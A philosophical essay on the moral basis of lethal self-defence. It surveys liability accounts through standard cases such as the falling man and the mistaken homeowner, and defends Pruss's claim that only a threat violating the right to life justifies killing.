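# Lethal Self-Defence and the Right to Life: Why the Kind of Wrong Matters

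## Self-defence, rights and wrongful threats

Self-defence is the use of force to stop an attack on oneself. Morality and law generally allow it, including killing, and only strict pacifists reject it outright. Philosophers disagree mostly about why it is permitted. This matters because the reason a person may kill in self-defence also determines whom they may kill and in response to what sort of threat. Part of the debate is about whether it matters what makes a threat wrong and whom it wrongs.

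The plainest example is a case called Murder, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021). Attacker is trying to kill Victim out of jealousy at Victim's success. Victim can save himself only by throwing a grenade that will kill Attacker. Nearly everyone thinks Victim may throw it.

To say that a defender "may" kill an attacker means that the killing is permissible, not just excusable. A person with an excuse has done something he ought not to have done, though he bears less blame for it, or none. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, stressed that a defender's position is better than that. In her example, a man who has long hated you steers a truck at you across a meadow, and you happen to have an antitank gun. She holds that you may blow up the truck, and that in doing so you do nothing wrong that others would need to forgive.

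But Attacker, like any human being, has a right to life, which presumably includes a right not to be killed. *Self-Defense and Rights* (Thomson, 1976) opens with this puzzle, which is harder than it looks.

### Rights, duties and wrongs

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) analysed rights into four elements, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as the privilege, the claim, the power and the immunity. The claim matters most for self-defence. A *claim-right* is a right held against someone who owes the holder a matching duty. If Ann lends Ben a ladder until Friday, she has a claim against him that he return it by then. A person has a privilege of doing something when they have no duty to refrain from it. Thomson says the truck driver has no privilege of killing you, so you have a claim against him that he not do it.

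A *directed duty* is a duty owed to a particular person, as when Jack promises his sister a lift to the airport and so owes it to her. According to *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, the direction makes a practical difference once somebody breaches the duty. If Jack breaks his promise, his apology and any redress should go to his sister, and she has the power to forgive him, which a disapproving neighbour does not.

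To *wrong* someone is to breach a duty owed to that person, so Jack wrongs his sister if he stays in bed. Acting wrongly may be a wider category. Someone who fells an ancient tree that belongs to nobody perhaps acts wrongly, but it is hard to say whom he wrongs. *The Significance of a Duty's Direction* also sets out problems with equating directed duties, which are owed to someone, with claim-rights. These problems matter little in the case of killing, since the duty not to kill Victim and Victim's right not to be killed are both as secure as anything in morality.

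Two further terms come from Thomson's 1976 lecture. To *infringe* a right is to do something its holder has a right that one not do, with or without justification. To *violate* a right is to infringe it wrongly. In her example, a child will die without protein, and a rich neighbour has a locked freezer full of steak on the back porch. The neighbour is out of reach for the weekend, so the only way to feed the child is to break in. Breaking in infringes the neighbour's right but does not violate it, whereas a thief who broke in for his own supper would violate it. Thomson's evidence that the neighbour still had the right is that the rescuer must pay for the freezer and the steak afterwards. The rescuer would owe nothing if the right had lapsed in the emergency.

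### Liability and lesser evil

The freezer example suggests one way to justify killing Attacker. Perhaps he keeps his right not to be killed, but something much more important outweighs it. Philosophers call this a *lesser-evil justification* for harming someone. The standard example is a bystander who turns a runaway trolley away from five people onto a track where it will kill one.

Murder does not fit the pattern, because throwing the grenade kills one person to save one, and a lesser-evil justification requires the good to be much greater than the harm. The standard explanation is that Attacker is *liable* to defensive harm, meaning that inflicting it does not wrong him, usually because of the threat he poses. In the terms of Vallentyne's *Defense of Self and Others against Culpable Rights-Violators*, the justification for harming Attacker "undercuts" his right, so that harming him does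 not wrong him, whereas the justification for harming the person on the side track "overrides" that person's right, so that the act is permissible but still wrongs them.

Three tests commonly separate the two cases. First, Attacker has no standing to complain about the grenade, while the person on the side track does have standing to complain. Second, Attacker's family cannot claim compensation, while many people think the other person's family can. Third, Attacker may not shoot Victim to stop him throwing the grenade, whereas some philosophers hold that a person facing a lesser-evil harm may resist it by force.

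The three tests are not equally reliable. Philosophers dispute the third even in the trolley case. On the second, Thomson thought that a duty to compensate proves that somebody infringed a right. But she did not suppose that a driver who turns his trolley onto one person to save five owes that person's heirs anything, and she still thought it open to say that he infringes the person's right. So the absence of a duty to compensate does not show that no right was infringed. Complaint is the most dependable test, though it comes close to restating the definition, since having a legitimate complaint about what someone did to you is more or less the same as having been wronged by them.

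Gerald Lang's *What Follows from Defensive Non-Liability?* (2017) sets out what liability is supposed to do in a theory of self-defence. It explains why only one party may use force. If both could claim self-defence, an attacker would regain the right to kill as soon as his victim resisted. Liability also limits whom the defender may harm. A victim may not save himself by grabbing a passer-by as a shield, because the passer-by is not liable. Without some such limit, a right of self-defence would become a right to survive at anyone's expense. Lang himself thinks that philosophers overrate liability and that the defender's own *non*-liability is more fundamental. But he is surely right that the word "liability" is only a placeholder by itself. A theory must still state when a person becomes liable and explain why that criterion is the right one.

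### Losing the right, or never having had it

There are two main accounts of why Attacker lacks a right not to be killed. On the forfeiture account, he had the right and lost it by attacking. On the other account, which philosophers often call specification, the right never covered his situation. Kai Draper takes this view, as does anyone who thinks the right to life has exceptions built into it.

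Thomson's 1976 lecture raised problems for both. In her case, Aggressor is bearing down on Victim in a tank, and Victim has an antitank gun. Suppose the tank stalls, and Aggressor climbs out to look at the engine, falls and breaks both ankles. Victim can now walk away, and he plainly may not shoot. An account on which Aggressor forfeited his right not to be killed must explain why. If Victim were a transplant surgeon with five dying patients who needed a heart, two kidneys and two lungs, killing Aggressor could save all five, and it would still be wrong. So the killing is not wrong merely because it has become pointless, but because Aggressor has regained his right not to be killed.

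A defender of forfeiture can agree and say that the right returns when the threat ends. Ford's *Rights-Based Justifications for Self-Defense* reports that Seumas Miller's version treats the right as suspended, not cancelled. Thomson anticipated this move and replied with a second tank driver, who is hallucinating and believes he is protecting his family. Victim may shoot this man too, she thought, but he is innocent and cannot have *forfeited* anything. If forfeiture applies only to villains, then a villain's bad intention must be part of what makes him lose his right, and he may well still have that intention after his ankles are broken, even on the way to jail.

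This last step is weaker than the rest of her argument. If forfeiture requires both an attack and a bad intention, it ends when the attack ends, even if the man is still plotting. The hallucinating driver remains a difficulty, because either something else explains why Victim may shoot him, or Victim may not shoot him.

Specification has a different weakness. Thomson once held a version on which nobody has a right not to be killed, only a right not to be killed *wrongly*. She came to see that this explains nothing, because it makes killing Aggressor permissible on the ground that he has no right against permissible killings. One can try to do better by stating the exceptions in factual terms, so that a person has a right not to be killed unless he is trying to kill someone who can survive only by killing him. But the list of exceptions then has to grow to include the hallucinating driver,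 a baby whom a third aggressor has strapped to the front of his tank, and the person on the trolley's side track. The only way to extend the list is to decide first when killing is permissible. Suzanne Uniacke's formulation, which Ford also reports, is tighter. It says that people have the right not to be killed only so long as they are not an unjust immediate threat to another person's life or to some interest of comparable weight. This avoids the circularity, because the injustice lies in what the attacker is doing to somebody else and not in what his victim does to him, but it doesn't explain what makes a threat unjust.

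Thomson also considered whether Victim's right is more stringent than Aggressor's, and found this explanation no better. A right to preserve one's life does not generally outweigh another person's right not to be killed. If it did, a starving man would be permitted to kill and eat his companion. In 1976 she concluded that the remaining explanations were all "marvelously ad hoc". By 1991 she was content to say that an attacker *lacks* the right not to be killed, and she set aside whether "forfeits" is the proper word for how he comes to lack it.

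We need not choose between forfeiture and specification here, because defenders of both must identify the same feature of a threat. Depending on the account, that feature either makes the threatener lose his right or defines an exception to it.

### Necessity and proportionality

Even when an attacker is liable to defensive harm, the force used against him must be necessary and proportionate. *Necessity* requires that no sufficiently good, less harmful means of defence be available, so Victim may not kill an attacker whom he could as easily stop by breaking his arm. *Proportionality* requires that defensive harm not be excessive relative to what it prevents, so a woman may not use a flamethrower on someone who is about to slap her. Philosophers debate both conditions, including whether a needless killing wrongs the attacker or is wrong in some other way. Neither condition specifies what kind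 of threat can justify lethal force in the first place.

### Which feature of the threat?

Attacker's threat in Murder has at least five features that might explain why he lacks protection:

1. It is lethal.
2. It is voluntary.
3. It is wrongful.
4. It wrongs Victim, the person threatened.
5. It violates Victim's right to life.

The fact that a threat is lethal and voluntary is not enough to justify killing in self-defence. In *Aggression and self-defense*, Alexander Pruss (2024) gives the example of a police officer who legitimately uses lethal force against a criminal. Her threat is lethal and entirely voluntary, yet the criminal may not kill her to escape it. Thomson had made the same point with a truck driver who attacks a victim armed with an antitank gun. If "she was going to kill me unless I killed her" were a sufficient defence, the driver could use it too as soon as his victim raised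 her gun. Thomson called this a bad joke. A follower of Hobbes might accept the driver's defence and say that all bets are off between people who will otherwise kill each other. Thomson asked why all bets would not then be off whenever a person will otherwise die, which would permit a starving prisoner to eat a baby.

Requiring the threat to be wrongful deals with the case of the police officer, since she does nothing wrong, but it raises the question of whether the threatener must also be at fault. Pruss was drawn both to a definition of aggression that requires culpability and to one that does not, and could not choose between them. On the culpability account, a threatener is liable only if he is blameworthy. Jeff McMahan's responsibility account requires less. Under it, a householder who reasonably mistakes the harmless twin of an escaped murderer for the murderer and takes aim at him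 is liable, because she is responsible for the danger to him. Thomson required no fault at all. Ford agrees with her in cases where one of two people must die, arguing that it is unfair to make a defender prove something about his attacker's state of mind. That argument confuses what makes a killing permissible with what a defender can establish in the moment.

The threatener's fault is a separate question from the kind of wrong he must be threatening, which remains open on any of these views about his mind. Most theorists assume that he must be about to wrong someone by violating her rights against harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, Joseph Bowen and James Goodrich have recently denied this. They hold that it is enough for his act to be impermissible, all things considered, even if it wrongs nobody.

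Thomson's 1991 account is the clearest statement of the more demanding view. Applied to the truck driver, it runs:

1. In the circumstances, you have a right that he not kill you.
2. If he kills you, he will violate that right.
3. If you do not kill him, he will kill you.
4. So he has no right that you not kill him.

Thomson said that the last line "surely" follows, but it follows only with the further principle that people lack a right not to be killed when killing them is the only way to stop them violating someone else's right not to be killed. The principle is attractive, and it concerns only that one right. Thomson added in a footnote that the right not to be killed is very stringent, and that you could not kill a man merely because he will otherwise violate your right that he not take your wallet or hat.

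In Murder the specificity makes no difference, because all five features are present. Finding out which of them matters requires cases that have some of the features but not others. Pruss (2024) offered one in *The need for a fine-grained deontology*, a month after his post on aggression. In his case, a police officer threatens an attacker with a gun she has promised not to use. Pruss took the case to show that only a threat that violates the right to life justifies lethal self-defence.

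## Threats from people who do nothing wrong: the infected roommate and the falling man

The officer who breaks her promise at least chooses to point a gun at someone. In July 2024, a month before he described her, Pruss asked whether an aggressor needs to choose anything at all. He assumed that lethal self-defence is permissible and that it requires an aggressor, and he listed four things the word might mean. An aggressor might be someone who threatens your life:

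1. voluntarily, culpably and wrongfully
2. voluntarily and wrongfully
3. voluntarily
4. in any way, voluntary or involuntary

Each definition drops a condition from the one above it and so permits more killing. Pruss argued mainly against the last, under which a person's state of mind does not affect whether you may kill him in self-defence.

The case of the criminal who may not shoot back at a police officer already counts against this definition, which is even broader than the third. But the officer is acting legitimately, and that alone could explain why the criminal may not shoot her. The case therefore doesn't show whether an *involuntary* threat could justify killing. To settle that, Pruss needed cases in which the person who poses the threat does nothing.

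### Alice, Bob and the air

Pruss imagines that Alice and Bob must share a locked room for a week. Alice has a new infection that is harmless to her but will kill Bob. If she dies within the next day, before she becomes contagious, Bob will live. On the broadest definition, Alice is an aggressor simply because she is alive, and Bob may kill her.

Pruss thinks this is clearly wrong, but he offers a further argument for readers who disagree. On the broadest definition, Bob may kill Alice even though her breathing is permissible. By the same reasoning, the fact that Bob's attack is permissible does not protect him. Once he attacks, he threatens her life, so she may kill him. The two may then fight to the death, each acting justly. Pruss finds this hard to believe except where both make a mistake of fact, for example if each takes the other for an attacking bear. He adds that the stronger would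 get to kill the weaker and survive, which in practice is very close to might making right.

The argument works against a definition that mentions only threats, but not against every view on which Bob may kill Alice. Suppose Alice lacks a right not to be killed because she is about to violate Bob's right to life. Then Bob does not wrong her by attacking, and she has no ground for fighting back. This view may still be wrong about Alice, but it treats the two threats differently, so it does not imply that both people may justly fight to the death.

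Other philosophers accept that the parties are on a par but disagree with Pruss about what follows. In *Self-Defense and Culpability*, Arneson (2018) suggests that when two blameless people endanger each other and one must die, each should have an equal chance of surviving, ideally decided by a coin flip. That would meet Pruss's complaint about the stronger party, though few people will think that Alice owes Bob a coin flip.

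Pruss's other example is more symmetrical. Two people are trapped in a spaceship with enough air for only one to survive until rescue. On the broadest definition, each is an aggressor against the other just by breathing. Pruss objects that this definition would also make a lone astronaut without enough air an aggressor against himself, which is plainly false. This is the weakest of his arguments, since a defender of the broad definition can say that it covers only threats to other people. The two-person case is harder to answer. Neither threat comes first or seems more unjust than the other, so an appeal to rights doesn't obviously help. One could deny that using up air another person needs amounts to killing him, but that would need its own argument.

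### Three replies to Pruss

Commenters on the post pushed Pruss to say more about why Alice is not an aggressor. One of them, Aiden, proposed that the virus, not Alice, attacks Bob. Pruss accepted the point and changed the case so that Alice spreads the virus by breathing. Aiden replied that breathing is part of merely staying alive, and that lethal defence is justified only against something beyond that. He then asked about a person whom a mad scientist has infected, who has no control over herself and is trying to stab people.

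Pruss did not answer, and the case is awkward for him. If the stabbing is voluntary, his second definition permits killing her, but his first does not because she is not to blame. If it is involuntary, neither definition permits her victim to kill her. Elsewhere in the thread, Pruss says mind-altering drugs might make someone's movements involuntary.

Christopher Michael asked why "wrongfully threatening one's life" would not be enough on its own. This criterion handles the police officer, the disease and the shared air. It also avoids the main problem with requiring culpability, which is that people surely may defend themselves against a mentally incapacitated attacker. To cover involuntary threats, he proposed counting any that would be wrongful if they were voluntary. Pruss replied with a case in which someone has implanted remote-controlled stimulators in a person's muscles, and the person's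 body attacks you. Pruss does not think you may kill this person, but Michael thought you may.

Pruss then compared the case to one in which Alice throws Bob off a cliff at you. Alice attacks you, but Bob does not. He said that calling Bob's flight "unjustified" is a category mistake, just as it would be if the wind had blown him off. Michael answered that he would count any harmful contact that is not morally justified, including contact that has no moral character at all. Pruss pointed out that on this definition you may kill an innocent person whose breath is slowly poisoning you with carbon dioxide in a sealed room.

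Pruss is right that Bob's fall is neither permissible nor impermissible, but it doesn't follow that stopping it is impermissible. Michael's best point was that self-defence is not a punishment. The right to it ends when the attack ends, even though the attacker still deserves to be punished, so it isn't obvious why the innocence of the person coming at you should matter. Pruss answered with the sealed room case, which is convincing only to people who share his intuition about it. Philosophers had been debating the same question for decades, using a case very like Bob's.

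### The falling man

In Robert Nozick's 1974 version, the wind blows a man down a well while you are trapped at the bottom. He will crush you and survive the fall unless you vaporise him with your ray gun. In Thomson's version, a villain pushes a fat man off the cliff where he is having a picnic, and you are lying on your deck below with your leg in traction. You have an awning that would deflect him onto the road. *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (McMahan, 2005) replaces the awning with a sun umbrella on which you can impale him, to make clear that you would be killing him and not merely letting him die. Most people believe that you may kill the falling man.

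Two more cases help to separate the accounts of liability. In one, a careful driver in a well-maintained car loses control of it through no fault of her own and will kill a pedestrian unless he blows up the car. The other is the homeowner who reasonably takes a murderer's harmless twin for the murderer and is about to kill him. The four main accounts give these verdicts:

| Account | Falling man | Careful driver | Mistaken homeowner |
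|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (Thomson) | liable | liable | liable |
| Responsibility (McMahan, Otsuka) | not liable | liable | liable |
| Moral status (Quong) | not liable | not liable | liable |
| Culpability (Ferzan) | not liable | not liable | not liable |

Thomson's account is called causal because it requires only that a person will cause your death without a right to do so. The falling man has no right to kill you, which she took to mean that he has a duty not to. If he lands on you, he will fail in that duty and so violate your right not to be killed. He therefore has no right that you not kill him.

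Several philosophers object that this view implies that stones can violate rights. Like the falling man, a falling stone has no right to kill you, so by the same reasoning it would have a duty not to, and would violate your right when it lands on you. McMahan appeals to Thomson's own account of rights, which holds that for you to have a right is for other people to be under a moral constraint. He argues that no such constraint can apply to a boulder, a charging tiger, or a man whose body someone else has thrown through the air.

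The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reply on Thomson's behalf, which it traces to Frances Kamm. Only moral agents have duties, and the falling man is a moral agent while a falling stone is not. A moral agent can also fail in a duty without exercising agency. If you promise to meet a friend for lunch and forget, you have failed in your duty even if you had no control over forgetting. The first point explains why the stone violates no duty. The lunch example is less convincing, because most people who forget an appointment could have written it down, whereas the falling man could have done nothing to prevent the villain's push.

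Another objection in the encyclopedia relies only on claims Thomson accepts. Someone who maliciously blocks your escape from a fire is presumably liable to defensive force. If violating a right requires no agency, his malice cannot be what makes him liable, so a person who blocks your way innocently should be liable too. But Thomson denied that you may harm innocent obstructors, so she needs a difference between them and the falling man other than fault or agency.

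McMahan concludes only that if the falling man will not violate your right, Thomson's principle that people lose protection by threatening rights could still be true but would not apply to him. On McMahan's own account, a person is liable if he is morally responsible, through action that lacks objective justification, for a threat of unjust harm. Michael Otsuka holds a similar view. According to the encyclopedia, he counts a person as responsible if she is of sound mind, in control of her actions and aware that what she is doing is dangerous. Otsuka (2013), in *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing*, adds that a person who is not responsible for being a threat is *immune* from liability. For Otsuka, the falling man has the same moral status as a bystander, whom you may not kill to save yourself.

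This means you must let the falling man crush you. McMahan (2018) accepts this, with a possible exception if the man would unavoidably die soon anyway. He holds that neither a bystander nor a non-responsible threatener forfeits the right not to be killed, and that killing either is not the lesser evil.

Quong agrees that the man is not liable but thinks you may kill him, because each of us may give our own life extra weight. On this view the man may also fight back, so Quong accepts the kind of fight that Pruss found incredible. It is hard to explain why this would not also allow a starving man to eat a baby, though Quong and others have proposed further principles to rule out such killings.

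Arneson offers some evidence that, even if you may kill the falling man, he differs from an ordinary attacker. You may kill a great many villains to save your own life, though perhaps not a billion. Hardly anyone thinks you may vaporise a series of innocent people who are falling towards you. Thomson can accept this, since she was comparing cases in which one person dies and one lives. But if both kinds of threatener lacked the right not to be killed, it would be hard to explain why numbers matter so much more when the threateners are innocent.

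Arneson also shows that a small change to the story can put one of the two people at fault. If the falling person is a climber of middling skill who chose to go without a rope above a busy path, it seems fair that she should die rather than you. But if she is an expert on a well-known climb, and you walked past the warning signs hoping to see somebody fall, it seems fair that you should die instead.

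### The careful driver

The driver is as blameless as the falling man, but unlike him, she acted. McMahan argues that she chose to drive a heavy car for her own purposes, knowing she ran a tiny risk of losing control. That risk has now become a threat to a pedestrian, and since the harm cannot be divided between them, it is fairer that she bear it. She lacks objective justification because no one may drive a car that is in fact about to kill an innocent person, however reasonable it was to set out.

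McMahan once thought that anyone who causes harm by a voluntary act is at least slightly responsible for it. He gave this up because of a case in which a villain has secretly rigged a man's mobile phone so that his next call will detonate a bomb tied to you. The man is about to make a call voluntarily. McMahan says he is no more responsible for the threat than the falling man is, because making a phone call is not the sort of thing that puts people at risk. The encyclopedia objects that the difference between the driver and the caller looks like one of degree, since it is possible for a villain to rig a phone. On McMahan's account, a small difference between two remote risks decides which of two blameless people is liable to lethal defence.

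Seth Lazar, whose objections the encyclopedia also reports, argues that such slight responsibility cannot defeat something as weighty as the right not to be killed. He adds that the pedestrian also took a risk by walking beside a road. In *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, Bazargan (2016) answers the point about the pedestrian by imagining the accident in a poor village where cars rarely appear. Each villager's chance of being hit is negligible, but the driver's chance of hitting one of them is not, so she alone is responsible.

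Bazargan partly agrees with Lazar about the severity of the result. He thinks a driver who is only minimally responsible is liable to some harm but not to death. The pedestrian may still kill her if he has no other defence, because the harm beyond what she is liable to is justified as a lesser evil. Bazargan says it is better to kill someone who is liable to a lot of harm than to let her kill someone who is liable to none. But if the driver's responsibility is as slight as Lazar thinks, she is liable to only a little harm. Nearly all the harm of killing her then has to be justified as a lesser evil, and killing one person to save one other does not normally meet that standard.

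Quong thinks the driver is not liable, because careful driving benefits everybody and nobody has a right that others refrain from it. When the driver sets out, she does not assume that any pedestrian lacks a right. But a pedestrian might have a right not to be crushed by a car even if she has no right that other people stay off the roads. If so, the driver threatens one of the pedestrian's rights.

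Pruss's definitions leave unclear whether the driver's status depends on her driving, which is voluntary, or on her car's swerve, which is not.

### The mistaken homeowner

Unlike the driver, the homeowner means to kill the person in front of her, which Quong takes to be the decisive difference. Her act is permissible on her evidence only if the twin has lost his right to life, and he hasn't. Quong holds that she is liable, even though she is not to blame, because she treats him as if he lacked a right that he has.

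David Clark criticised this account in 2026. According to the encyclopedia's summary, he argues that it makes liability depend on mistakes about who has which rights, although people can also become liable through mistakes about whether they are endangering anyone. To take an example that is not Clark's, a demolition worker who presses the plunger because he wrongly believes the building is empty has made no mistake about anybody's rights. Clark also argues that the account implies that a person who wrongly believes that killing someone is the lesser evil is not liable, since she may fully recognise that her victim has a right to life. He thinks that the idea of treating people "as if" they lacked rights, on its best reading, supports Thomson's causal account. The first two criticisms show that Quong's condition is too narrow to be the only ground of liability, but they do not show that the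 homeowner is not liable.

On Kimberly Ferzan's culpability account, a person is liable only if she is blameworthy, so the homeowner, who made a mistake that anyone might have made, is not liable. Ferzan rejects the idea that the homeowner is liable because she gambled, since holding her fire would also have been a gamble, with her own life. Bazargan replies that gambling with someone else's life is morally different from gambling with your own. The homeowner's case is stronger if she believes that the man at the door is about to murder her child. Parents are plausibly required to protect their children, and it seems unfair that she should lose her right to life by doing what, on all her evidence, she must do. McMahan concedes that the homeowner may come closer than the driver to escaping liability, but he points out that she, unlike the driver, knows she is threatening somebody.

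Ferzan's account is attractive for how it handles uncertainty. McMahan (2005), in *Self-Defense and Culpability*, discusses her example of an attacker who loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a man's head and starts to squeeze the trigger. The man kills her, and the chamber turns out to have been empty. Ferzan says he was justified, because the attacker culpably forced him to decide without knowing whether it was loaded. But then culpability makes someone liable even where there was no threat, and McMahan asks what the person must be culpable *for*. He imagines a pedestrian crossing a road who could very slightly reduce his risk of being run over by shooting one of the approaching drivers. That driver is lying to his wife on the phone. He is culpable and dangerous to a tiny degree, but it would be absurd to say that his lie makes him liable to defensive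 force from the pedestrian.

The husband's lie wrongs his wife but has nothing to do with the danger to the pedestrian, so McMahan's example shows that the wrong must at least be connected to the threat. McMahan thinks a culpable attempt to kill might make a person liable even if it poses no threat, but he admits that he cannot find a principled distinction between such an attempt and the husband's lie.

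All four accounts tie liability to wronging somebody. Ferzan and McMahan define an unjust threat as one to which the victim is not liable, so that carrying it out would wrong him. James Goodrich and Bowen (2025) reject this requirement in *In defense of no one*, and they quote Thomson and Quong to show how widely philosophers accept it. Thomson says that the falling man and the drivers will "violate your rights", and Quong asks whether a person "threatens the moral rights of others". The four accounts disagree about how much agency it takes to threaten a right, and about whether threatening one is enough for liability. The promise-breaking officer meets all their requirements for agency, since she knows what she is doing and has no excuse for breaking her word, so her liability depends on what kind of wrong she threatens.

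## A police officer threatens an attacker with a gun she promised not to use

In his August post, Pruss attacks a view close to the two definitions of aggression he could not choose between in July. On this view, a lethal threat justifies killing the person who makes it if the threat is wrongful, and perhaps also voluntary, culpable, or both. The threat in his counterexample meets all these conditions.

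A police officer is carrying her own gun and her best friend's, which she is taking to a shop for minor cosmetic repairs and has promised him not to use. You threaten her. She has always wanted to know how it feels to threaten someone with his gun, so she breaks her promise and pulls it on you. Although her threat is lethal, wrongful, voluntary and culpable, you may not kill her in self-defence.

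If the officer had no other weapon, her promise would surely not bind her, since nobody has to die to keep a promise about a gun, and her threat would not be wrongful. But she could have drawn her own gun, so the promise still binds her, and she broke it on a whim, so she has no excuse. Pruss doesn't say how you threatened her, but the case works only if you put her life, or something comparably important, in danger. If you had only been about to slap her, she would violate your right to life by shooting you with any gun.

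### Two repairs that fail

One could object that the officer wrongs her friend, not you, and that perhaps a lethal threat justifies killing only if it wrongs the person threatened. Pruss responds by supposing that you are the friend. The officer then wrongs you by pulling the gun, because she breaks her promise to you, but he thinks this wrong has no bearing on whether you may kill her.

The officer seems to wrong you even though you are attacking her, because she has her own gun and can defend herself fully while keeping her word. If your gun were all she had, you could no longer hold her, as the friend you attacked, to her promise not to use it. Attackers do not lose every claim against their victims. The officer may not take your wallet while she has you at gunpoint, and your claim about the gun seems to survive in the same way. Uwe Steinhoff (2015), however, argues in *Shortcomings of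 and Alternatives to the Rights-Forfeiture Theory of Justified Self-Defense* that a culpable attacker loses rights even against some harms that do nothing to stop the attack. If you have lost your claim about the gun too, this version of the case is no objection to the repair.

The other repair is to say that perhaps only a gravely wrongful threat can justify killing, and breaking a promise about a gun is a fairly minor wrong. Pruss responds by supposing that the officer swore an oath before God and the community not to use this gun. Breaking the oath is a grave wrong, but he says it surely doesn't permit you to kill her.

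Readers who give oaths little weight can replace the oath with a variation on Steinhoff's example of a homicidal madman. Suppose the officer knows that a madman will kill a hundred people the moment she draws her friend's gun, and she draws it anyway. Her act is extremely wrong. You still may not kill her to save yourself, and killing her would no longer save the hundred, because the madman already has his signal.

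### The argument in steps

Both repairs start from a wrongful threat and add something to it. Pruss concludes that the threat has to be wrong in a particular way. It must wrong the person threatened by violating that person's right to life, and not, say, by breaking a promise. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. If a wrongful, voluntary and culpable lethal threat were enough to justify killing the person who makes it, you could kill the officer when she draws her friend's gun. You may not.
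2. If it were enough that the threat also wrongs the person threatened, you could kill her when the gun is yours and she made the promise to you. You may not.
3. If it were enough that the threat is gravely wrong, you could kill her when she breaks her oath. You may not.
4. So none of these conditions is enough.
5. What all three versions lack, and ordinary cases of justified self-defence have, is a threat that violates the threatened person's right to life.
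6. So a lethal threat justifies lethal self-defence only if it wrongs the person threatened by violating his right to life.
7. A moral theory can contain this condition only if it can say whom an act wrongs and in what way.
8. So a deontology that gives a correct account of self-defence must be fine-grained.

If the three verdicts are correct, they refute the three conditions, because a condition cannot be enough to justify killing if a case meets it and killing is still not permitted. But the verdicts do not prove Pruss's own condition, which depends on being the best explanation of them. All three versions might also lack some other feature that explains the verdicts. Pruss is suitably cautious, introducing the proposal with a "maybe" and saying only that it sounds right to him.

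He also seems to think that his condition is enough, not just required, since he describes it as "the kind of wrongful lethal threat that justifies lethal self-defense". Presumably he means that it is enough when the killing is also necessary and proportionate. His cases are no evidence either way, because the condition is absent in all of them.

Pruss finds it interesting that the conclusion holds even for people who deny that every wrong act wrongs someone. Someone who thinks that felling the ancient tree is wrong, although it wrongs nobody, would still need the idea of wronging a person in a particular way to say when one may kill in self-defence.

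### Why the promise does not protect you

Because you are attacking the officer, you are liable to lethal force, so for the moment you have no right that she not kill you. Her promise does not restore that right, because it only rules out using a particular gun. She could keep the promise and still kill you with her own gun without wronging you. So the promise never protected your life, even if she made it to you.

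Pruss does not argue for this, but there is a reason to believe it beyond the example. Whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it. Suppose the officer's promise to her friend did make it permissible for you to kill her. If the friend then phoned her and said she could use his gun, you would lose that permission. It is very hard to believe that whether you may kill her could depend on a phone call between her and her friend, when nothing has changed between her and you.

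The officer acts wrongly in threatening you, yet you have no complaint. Steinhoff shows that these are compatible. He argues that just as one can justifiably infringe a person's right, one can unjustifiably do something to a person who has no right against it. Suppose a pharmacist has told Pauline she may smash his window whenever she likes, since he would welcome the publicity. Pauline knows that his insane brother will kill a hundred innocent people if she does. Smashing the window would be wrong, but it would not infringe the pharmacist's rights.

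Another of Steinhoff's examples is closer to the officer's case. Jill is about to murder Bill. Gabi believes Jill is innocent but shoots her in the arm for financial gain, and happens to save Bill. Steinhoff holds that Gabi acts impermissibly but that Jill has no valid complaint against her. It would be odd to say that Gabi owes a would-be murderer compensation. Likewise, the officer acts wrongly, but you have no complaint about the danger to your life. If the gun is yours, you can complain about her using it, and perhaps she owes you an apology for that, but not for shooting you.

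### A case in which you may shoot

Pruss's verdict is the same in all three versions, and a strict pacifist would agree with it each time. To test his proposal properly, we also need a case in which you may kill the officer and little else has changed. His post does not contain one, but we can add one. You attack the officer, then drop your weapon and raise your hands. She sees that you have surrendered and, out of anger, aims her own gun at you. You may shoot her if you can reach your weapon and nothing else will stop her.

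In this case she breaks no promise. But your attack is over, so you have regained your right not to be killed, as Thomson's tank driver with the broken ankles did. If a wrongful, voluntary and culpable lethal threat were all that mattered, this case would be no different from the one with the friend's gun. Pruss's condition explains the difference, because the officer threatens to violate your right to life only in the case where you have surrendered.

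The two wrongs can also occur together. Suppose you surrender and the officer then aims her friend's gun at you. She breaks her promise to him and threatens to violate your right to life. You may shoot her, but you would be permitted to do so even if she had broken no promise.

| The officer aims | You are still attacking her | You have surrendered |
|---|---|---|
| her own gun | She wrongs nobody. You may not kill her. | She threatens to violate your right to life. You may kill her. |
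| her friend's gun | She wrongs her friend. You may not kill her. | She wrongs her friend and threatens to violate your right to life. You may kill her. |

Changing the gun never changes what you may do. Surrendering does.

The answers in this case would all be the same if the officer were a shopkeeper, with her own pistol and her friend's under the counter, and you came in to kill her. They therefore don't depend on two views about the police. Some people will hesitate to say that anyone may shoot a police officer, even one who is about to murder him, and others may think an attacker must not shoot at the police because they have a special authority to use force.

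### Who started the fight

In each of Pruss's versions you attacked first, so a simpler explanation of why you may not shoot might be that a person who starts a fight may not kill to get out of it. Christopher Michael had made a similar point in the July discussion. Pruss objected that Michael's view would let you kill Bob to stop him from landing on you even if you had thrown Bob at yourself. Michael replied that you lose your entitlement to defend yourself when you are the immediate cause of the danger.

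Ferzan has a more developed view of this kind, about provocation. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to explain it, Enemy wants to punch Rival, so he insults Rival's mother to make Rival attack him. Rival prepares to punch him, and Enemy can prevent this only by punching Rival. Ferzan holds that Rival may not throw the punch and that Enemy is not liable to it, but that Enemy may not defend himself, because he engineered the situation. If she is right, people can lose the permission to defend themselves while keeping the right not to be harmed. Perhaps you are in Enemy's position. If so, the officer might be about to violate your right to life, and the only reason you may not resist would be that you started the conflict.

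The case in which you surrender counts against this, because you began that fight too. Starting a fight therefore does not always remove your permission to kill in self-defence, and it does not always do so even while the fight is going on. The encyclopedia reports an objection to Ferzan by Lisa Hecht, which assumes that someone who throws a punch and meets a lethal response may defend herself against it. She started the fight and hasn't surrendered, but she may defend herself because a punch does not make her liable to be killed. Knowingly walking into danger does not remove the permission either. When another commenter suggested in July that foreseeing a danger makes you responsible for it, Pruss replied that a traveller with weighty reasons to cross pirate-infested seas may use lethal force against pirates who attack him.

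So the objector has to make the narrower claim that your current lethal attack on the officer is why you may not shoot her. This is true, but it is not an alternative to Pruss's explanation, because on most accounts of liability, making that attack is how you lost your right not to be killed.

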